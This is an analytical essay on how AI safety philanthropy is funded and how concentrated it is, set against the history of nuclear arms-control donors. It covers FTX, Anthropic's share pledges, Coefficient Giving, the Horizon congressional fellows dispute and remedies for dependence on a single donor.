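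The collapse also embarrassed people outside AI safety. In June 2022 Toma urged donors worried about nuclear weapons to fund lobbying and political action committees, which raise money for election campaigns. She wrote that Bankman-Fried had "nailed it" on the importance of political power, and noted that he was giving to candidates that year. A committee he financed had spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate for Congress in Oregon who had worked on AI policy and pandemic prevention. Flynn had lost his primary in May.

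Prosecutors later said that Bankman-Fried had used customers' money to help pay for more than $100 million in political donations, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. Toma could not have known about the fraud, and her argument doesn't depend on him. Only governments decide nuclear policy, so donors who want to change it need political influence. But when a cause relies on a donor's political influence, his disgrace also damages its reputation.

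### Shares in AI companies

FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2022. Its bankruptcy managers sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying FTX's creditors. Anthropic shares could now become the largest new source of money for AI safety.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and six co-founders own about 10 percent of the company. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. Anthropic has also put 5 percent of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. It matches the shares that employees pledge to charity, three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff.

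The figures and terms below come from the company's filings and press estimates, as reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The values are based on the offer price of $83 a share.

| Source | Approximate value | When money could move | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable | Anthropic owns the fund; no lobbying or political giving |
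| Employees' pledges and company match | $66 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 | Shares may sit in donor-advised funds, which have no yearly minimum payout |
| Co-founders' pledge | $112 billion | Partly from spring 2027, the rest by November 2027 | "Voluntary, revocable", with no recipients named |

These values change with the share price. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledge at the last private share price. Less than four weeks later, the pledge was worth about $32 billion more, although none of it had been donated. By the third day of trading, the other two sources were worth about $12 billion less than an early estimate.

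None of this money is reserved for AI safety. Anthropic said the fund might make large donations to charities or payments to particular groups of people, such as workers who lose income because of AI. The fund is a limited liability company, so the minimum payout for private foundations does not apply. The ban on lobbying and political giving rules out part of the policy work that AI safety groups do, although Anthropic can still finance campaigns from its own budget, as it did with Public First Action.

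However, the three sources add up to about $248 billion at the offer price, and even 1 percent of that would be $2.5 billion, more than Manifund expects all private funders to give to AI safety in 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*, the pledges, the matching programme and the fund together cover about a fifth of the company's shares. Benjamin Soskis, the historian who studied the Nunn–Lugar grants, told the Associated Press that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe", but he expected AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones.

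Coefficient Giving is already preparing for this money. It wants its grantees to hire and plan now so that they can use later gifts well, though it admits that nobody knows how much will come or when. This is sensible if the gifts arrive, but if they don't, organisations that have doubled or tripled in size will have larger payrolls and still depend on the same main donor.

The OpenAI Foundation, the other new source tied to an AI company, held about 26 percent of OpenAI after the company restructured in October 2025. Its "AI resilience" programme is broader than AI safety and covers biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. In June 2026 the foundation said it was completing more than $130 million in grants under that programme. By November it had not published a list of the grants, and researchers had no way to apply. Manifund's figure of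 $250 million for 2026 is therefore mostly a guess.

### Other donors and their terms

Donors disagree about whether AI safety groups should take money that depends on AI companies doing well. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies, their employees, governments or political parties active in AI policy. It pools gifts from several countries so that no donor dominates, and it concentrates on Europe and Asia, including China.

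Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic. KSL reported, citing a spokesperson, that they moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. In October 2026 Coefficient said that when it invests in AI companies for charitable reasons, it will by default give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. This is meant to keep its policy grants independent of any financial interest in the companies those policies would affect. Removing the profit motive does not make the donors neutral, since Coefficient still decides which ideas about AI to support.

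Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype and invested early in Anthropic, openly uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund to support efforts to restrict AI, such as liability laws, limits on the speed of development and off-switches. He offered Lightcone Commons $10 million on condition that other donors matched it, which is one of the few terms in the field designed to bring in more funders. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant to the researcher John Wentworth because of public statements that it found objectionable.

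In September 2026 Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million over three to seven years to people and young organisations working on AI safety. That is between €7 million and €17 million a year, depending on how quickly he chooses to give it. Another funder, the Navigation Fund, which is the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once said it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund found little evidence of that giving, and the foundation has removed the statement from its website.

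Some smaller funders are also closing. The Long-Term Future Fund, which gave $5–6 million a year until 2024, announced in August 2026 that it would shut, and a successor took over part of its work. A safety fund that AI companies set up through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, appears to be winding down. The money lost is small compared with Coefficient's growth, but the Long-Term Future Fund specialised in small grants to individuals, who often have no other track record to show a large donor.

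### Humanity AI and MacArthur's AI programme

The older foundations have mostly taken up AI issues other than safety. In October 2025 ten of them, including Ford, Mellon, Packard and MacArthur, announced Humanity AI, a coalition that plans to spend $500 million over five years. MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, lead it. It covers democracy, education, culture, work and security, and mainly aims to give the public more say in how AI develops. Security overlaps with AI safety, but most of the rest is closer to public-interest technology. Even if the full $100 million a year counted as AI safety funding, Coefficient's share of the 2026 total would fall only from 54 to 51 percent.

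By August 2026 MacArthur had added AI Opportunity to its Big Bets, the time-limited programmes that once included its nuclear work. *Increasing Our Charitable Giving Through 2028* (MacArthur Foundation, 2026) lists it alongside climate, criminal justice and local news. The programme's name and MacArthur's part in Humanity AI both suggest a concern with who benefits from AI. Manifund does not count the foundation among AI safety's funders. The name is weak evidence about individual grants, and some of them may pay for work on serious harm. But on present evidence, MacArthur has moved from nuclear weapons to AI without becoming a funder of AI safety.

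## Which lessons carry over to AI safety, and which do not

Most published comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons deal with treaties, inspections and arms races, and only a few compare the donors. One is *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety, posted in the weeks before Joe Biden took office. It opens with the Nunn–Lugar Act and credits Carnegie and MacArthur with paying for the research behind it. Open Philanthropy said such stories inspired its grants, but accepted that it might never fund anything as valuable in AI. A footnote adds that the risks from AI may be nothing like those from unsecured warheads, and that the post is not a call for urgent AI arms control. The Nunn–Aspin bill had already proposed paying to destroy Soviet weapons before Ashton Carter briefed the senators. The post leaves this out,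 which makes the research look more decisive than it was.

Campos and Schiff are more critical. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, they group AI safety with other elite-led efforts, including the nuclear safety community, and argue that AI safety has much to learn from movements with mass support, such as environmentalism and animal welfare.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up* compares funding for nuclear work, which had shrunk to about $30 million a year, with the hundreds of millions going to AI safety, and treats nuclear work as more neglected. Founders Pledge keeps a reserve fund for emergencies and says it might spend it if a major funder left nuclear security, biosecurity or AI safety.

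MacArthur's president, Palfrey, has also written about what philanthropy can teach people who work on AI. His historical examples in *Countering the AI Arms Race* come from climate cooperation, such as the international panel of climate scientists. He does not mention the foundation's four decades of grants for work on the nuclear arms race.

### Expertise before a crisis

In 1991 Congress had only weeks to act on Soviet weapons, and it could do so partly because Carnegie had for years paid people to study them. AI safety donors have tried to prepare experts in the same way, and governments have since adopted some of the policies those experts proposed.

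The clearest example is export controls on computer chips. In December 2019 Saif Khan, a researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommended that the United States and its allies restrict exports to China of the machines that make advanced chips. Open Philanthropy had launched the centre that year. Khan and the centre's founding director, Jason Matheny, both went on to work in the Biden White House, which imposed broad controls on chips and chipmaking machines in October 2022. Japan and the Netherlands added their own restrictions in 2023. The case closely resembles Nunn–Lugar and has the same weakness, which is that the research supported an idea officials already had. When Khan was writing, the first Trump administration was already pressing the Dutch government to block sales of the most advanced machines.

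Government testing of AI models is another example. In 2021 Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments measure what AI systems can do instead of relying on companies to tell them. Two years later Britain set up the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. Because Clark worked for an AI company, private donors can claim only part of the credit.

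RAND, a large policy research organisation that Matheny joined as president in 2022, has also claimed influence. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Matheny told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action". That month, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office and later loosened some of the export controls on chips. The Nunn–Lugar programme has lasted much longer because Congress created it through a law that both parties voted for.

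The best reason to doubt this lesson is that nobody in 1991 seriously disputed that it would be good to secure loose warheads. AI policy has no such agreed direction. Open Philanthropy wrote that it did not know whether stricter American and European rules would reduce the risk of catastrophe, or increase it by moving AI development to countries with lower safety standards. It called this "sign uncertainty", meaning that a policy might do harm even if the campaign for it succeeded, and it illustrated the cost with two imaginary grants of $1 million:

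- **No risk of harm:** a 40 percent chance of 100 units of benefit and a 60 percent chance of nothing. The expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, at $25,000 each.
- **Some risk of harm:** the same 40 percent chance of 100 units, a 20 percent chance of losing 100 and a 40 percent chance of nothing. The expected benefit is 40 − 20 = 20 units, at $50,000 each.

The second grant is just as likely to succeed but is worth half as much. A donor who trains experts for a crisis also has to hope they will recommend the right thing.

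AI expertise also goes out of date faster than nuclear expertise. A physicist who understood Soviet warheads in 1985 still understood them in 1991. Campos and Schiff point out that the design behind ChatGPT was a proof of concept in 2017, and that a breakthrough can make a line of research or a policy proposal obsolete. Funders therefore have a reason to support people who can change subjects, and perhaps to worry less about having a finished plan ready.

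### When the main donor leaves

MacArthur's withdrawal hurt grantees most where they had few other large donors. AI safety depends even more on a single funder, since Coefficient expects to provide more than half of the field's private funding in 2026.

Dependence matters more than it may seem to when the grants are arriving. Suppose two groups each spend $1.2 million a year, or $100,000 a month, and each has $600,000 in reserve. Group A gets 70 percent of its income from one donor and Group B gets 25 percent from the same donor. The donor leaves, and neither group finds new money or cuts its spending. The reserve then lasts for

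months = reserve ÷ (monthly budget × donor's share)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of income from the donor | 70% | 25% |
| Income lost each month | $70,000 | $25,000 |
| How long the reserve lasts | 8.6 months | 24 months |
| How long it lasts if the group cuts spending by 20% | 12 months | 120 months |
| Reserve needed to last 24 months without cuts | $1.68 million | $600,000 |

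Although both groups started with six months of spending in the bank, Group B can nearly balance its budget with a modest cut, while Group A would have a year to replace most of its income or close. In practice Group A would have to decide sooner, because it needs money for redundancy pay and its best staff would start leaving.

The calculation also assumes that Group B's other donors are independent of the departing one. If 30 percent of Group B's income comes from a pooled fund, and the departing donor supplies half of that fund, Group B actually depends on that donor for 40 percent of its income, and its reserve lasts 15 months. This is a realistic problem in AI safety, where Dustin Moskovitz also contributes to funds other than Coefficient.

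However, AI safety has attracted new donors much more easily than the nuclear field has, and it recovered from the loss of FTX's funding. That recovery is only partly reassuring, because much of the new money came from the field's largest remaining donor, so the field could not recover the same way if that donor left.

### Donor-funded fellows in Congress

The Iran campaign showed that opponents can use a shared funder to discredit people who sincerely agree with one another. In October 2023, people working on AI safety faced a similar accusation over staff in Congress.

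Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Politico said Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" in 2022. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation for the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for companies that build advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for such placements.

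Critics had different complaints. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought the fellows' focus on extinction would distract Congress from bias and misinformation, and that licensing would entrench the leading companies. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, said fellows should not work on subjects where their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, wanted full disclosure. He asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC using a supposedly independent foundation to pay for foreign policy staff.

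Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, test applicants' beliefs about AI or choose which offices fellows joined. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said it had played no active part in selecting or placing fellows, and that licensing would burden the richest companies most. The Senate offices that answered said their members made their own decisions or that senior aides supervised the fellows.

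Some of the evidence supports the critics. A 2022 Open Philanthropy document said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, although it also said it valued ideological diversity. Neither organisation would say how much Open Philanthropy was still paying. The claim that the fellows served the donor's business interests is weaker. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million. But OpenAI's chief executive had called for licensing and an Anthropic co-founder had publicly opposed it, so no position on Blumenthal's plan could have suited both companies.

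The story became harsher as others repeated it. In *Fortune*, Lazzaro (2023) described Horizon as "covertly wielding influence across Washington". "Covertly" is too strong, because Horizon had listed its fellows on its website, where Politico found many of them. But a voter dealing with a senator's office would have had little reason to suspect that a donor was paying one of the staff.

A friendlier profile, Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, presented Horizon as a remedy for Congress's lack of technical staff. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* recommended Horizon to donors partly because every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service. Supporters see that figure as proof that the programme trains public servants, but a critic could cite it as proof of lasting influence.

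The *Washington Examiner*, a conservative outlet, later repeated the accusation in an article that also covered RAND. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including the youth-led group Encode, to find out whether Musk was funding them. Encode denied that he was funding it. No comparable dispute over fellows seems to have broken out in 2026.

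The accusation may do little damage. Ploughshares survived its dispute, and donors still recommended Horizon after Politico's story. Horizon's fellowships also differ from Ploughshares' Iran grants, which paid people to argue for a conclusion Ploughshares had already chosen. A fellow works for a senator, who can ignore the advice. MacArthur's fellowships in Congress are the closer nuclear parallel. The lesson applies best to grants for open campaigning, where the donor does choose the conclusion.

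### Goals with deadlines

MacArthur tied its nuclear grants to reaching an agreement by 2030, and it left the whole field when the agreement looked out of reach. Open Philanthropy, AI safety's main donor, has avoided this problem by not committing to such a target. It wrote that it had no fixed list of intermediate goals in AI policy because its expectations were changing too quickly.

Donors can still leave for other reasons. Campos and Schiff describe how Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation that supports AI safety researchers, closed one of its core programmes because it could not tell whether the work was making AI safer or speeding up its development. MacArthur's evaluators feared that its grants were achieving too little, but a donor in AI may also stop because a grant seems to have done harm.

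But deadlines may make more sense in AI than they did in arms control. People in the nuclear field could defend five quiet years by pointing out that its successes came about once a decade. Many AI safety donors expect the most important decisions within a few years, and for them a grant that produces results in 2038 may be too late. They have good reason to set dates for particular projects. They would repeat MacArthur's mistake only if they let one missed date decide whether to keep funding the field.

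### The case for one large donor

A single large donor can move quickly. Open Philanthropy's first grant was large enough for Georgetown's centre to hire dozens of people without waiting for a second funder, and the centre was advising the government within two years. The centre received another $42 million in 2021. Ten donors would have had to agree on the idea first, or the director would have had to persuade them one at a time.

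Campos and Schiff note that people who understand machine learning well enough to judge a proposal are hard to hire as grant makers. Manifund counted 70 full-time staff working on AI safety at Coefficient, 13 at Longview and two at the OpenAI Foundation. If the OpenAI Foundation gives the $250 million that Manifund expects in 2026, each of its two staff will be responsible for $125 million, compared with about $14 million each at Coefficient. New donors would spread the risk, but some of them would have much less expertise in choosing grants.

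One donor with a view of the whole field can pay for research, training and advice to officials as parts of one plan. Grantees also spend less time asking for money. To cover an annual budget of $1.2 million, a group would need 24 grants of $50,000, roughly the median grant at Ploughshares. If each application and its reports took 40 hours, the group would spend 960 hours a year on them, about half of one employee's time.

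These are real advantages, but they do not require one donor to dominate. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, another Effective Altruism Forum essay, argues that one organisation is unlikely to be good at assessing both $100 million grants and $100,000 grants to new projects, because they need different research and a different tolerance for risk. It also points out that FTX's collapse did great damage even though its foundation was a fairly small part of the field. The arguments for concentration are strongest when an organisation is being started, and weaker once it has a record that other donors can judge.

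### How money for AI differs

If every private donor left AI safety, much of the research would continue, because AI companies employ many safety researchers. The nuclear field had no comparable employers outside government. Companies also draw people and organisations away from independent work. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*, a venture capitalist offered to raise $100 million for EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory, if it gave up its charitable status. Its leader refused, though the sum was more than 30 times the laboratory's annual budget. Losing donors would therefore most harm the work that companies have little reason to pay for, such as checking their claims or arguing for rules they dislike.

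Some donors' wealth also comes from the companies they want to restrain. MacArthur's fortune came from insurance and property, so a treaty on warheads made little difference to it. Campos and Schiff think that close ties between AI companies and safety donors may discourage grants for work the companies would find too hostile. In the forum discussion *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship, and EA*, a commenter cited the activist Holly Elmore's claim that effective altruist organisations avoid funding public campaigns for a pause in AI development to keep their influence with the companies. No one in the discussion proved this, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, does fund efforts to restrict AI.

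Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017. Campos and Schiff report that some people in the field think the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so accelerated the technology they fear. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant bought some say over its approach to safety. They are probably right about the money, since OpenAI soon raised far more from investors, but that also makes it doubtful that $30 million bought much influence for long.

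Governments now fund AI safety, which gives the field a second source of money. The nuclear field also had government funding, but Persbo and Seyle recount that it shrank, as foundation funding did. The American AI Safety Institute was set up in 2023, and in 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and changed its emphasis.

Public concern about AI is growing, whereas fear of nuclear war had faded by the time MacArthur left. In 2023 prominent researchers called for a pause in AI development, Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google to warn about the technology, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement comparing its dangers to pandemics and nuclear war. Protesters have since marched to Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader public base may be the only way for the field to achieve its goals. But AI safety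 today may be closer to the period just after the freeze marches, when Carnegie and MacArthur started their nuclear programmes, than to 2020. The public alarm of the early 1980s lasted less than ten years.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Multi-year general support.** MacArthur's five-year grant gave Brookings time to develop cooperative security, but nobody seems to have compared how groups with general support and groups with project grants fared when a funder left. Long commitments help even when they come from a dominant donor. If the donor must still pay Group A for two years after deciding to leave, the group has about 33 months before its reserve runs out, longer than Group B would have with no notice. A long commitment may also tie a donor to work that a breakthrough has made obsolete, but general support reduces that risk because the grantee can change its plans.

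The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation survived the loss of its MacArthur grant. Its net assets would have covered the gap for about fifteen years if it could have spent them all. This is only one case, and the Center was lucky to have such reserves, since few donors like to fund them.

A reserve that donors hold for the whole field is less proven. The Founders Pledge fund responded to MacArthur's exit by paying for Toma's study of the funding gap, but a group about to miss payroll needs cash.

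MacArthur's grantees had years of notice, unlike FTX's. The people Inside Philanthropy interviewed about MacArthur's closing programmes praised the staff for guiding them through the process and helping them find other money. Nuclear grantees still had the hardest time because their field had so few other funders. The final evaluation for the MacArthur Foundation said that the programme had ended "at a sensitive moment". Notice helps only if other funders have money to give. AI safety groups would find it easier to replace lost funding, unless the donor that left was Coefficient.

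**A spread of donors.** Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, told potential donors that many of its best grantees wanted only a minority of their money to come from any one source, such as Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. To encourage this, it has also offered to match other donors' gifts dollar for dollar. A grantee's own limit can work like a match. If a group will take no more than half of its income from Good Ventures, each new dollar from elsewhere lets it accept one more from Good Ventures. With a limit of 25 percent, each new dollar lets it accept only 33 cents more (0.25 ÷ 0.75).

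The same rule makes losses worse. If a group gets $500,000 from Good Ventures and $500,000 from others, then loses $200,000 of the outside money, it would have to give up $200,000 from Good Ventures to stay within a limit of half its budget. Groups would do better to treat such limits as targets and relax them in an emergency. Campos and Schiff suggest looking beyond wealthy donors to a broad base of supporters, who are less likely to leave all at once. The nuclear evidence for that is mixed, since peace groups had many small donors in the 1980s and lost many of them when the Cold War ended.

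**Public disclosure.** Ploughshares was accused of secretly buying support for the Iran deal even though it published its grants, but publishing them made the accusation easier to answer. NPR's failure to tell its listeners about its Ploughshares funding did more damage than any omission from an annual report. Similarly, in Congress, a list of fellows on Horizon's website is useful to journalists, but senators could do more by naming the funder wherever they name the fellow. Donors could make that a condition of paying the fellow's salary.
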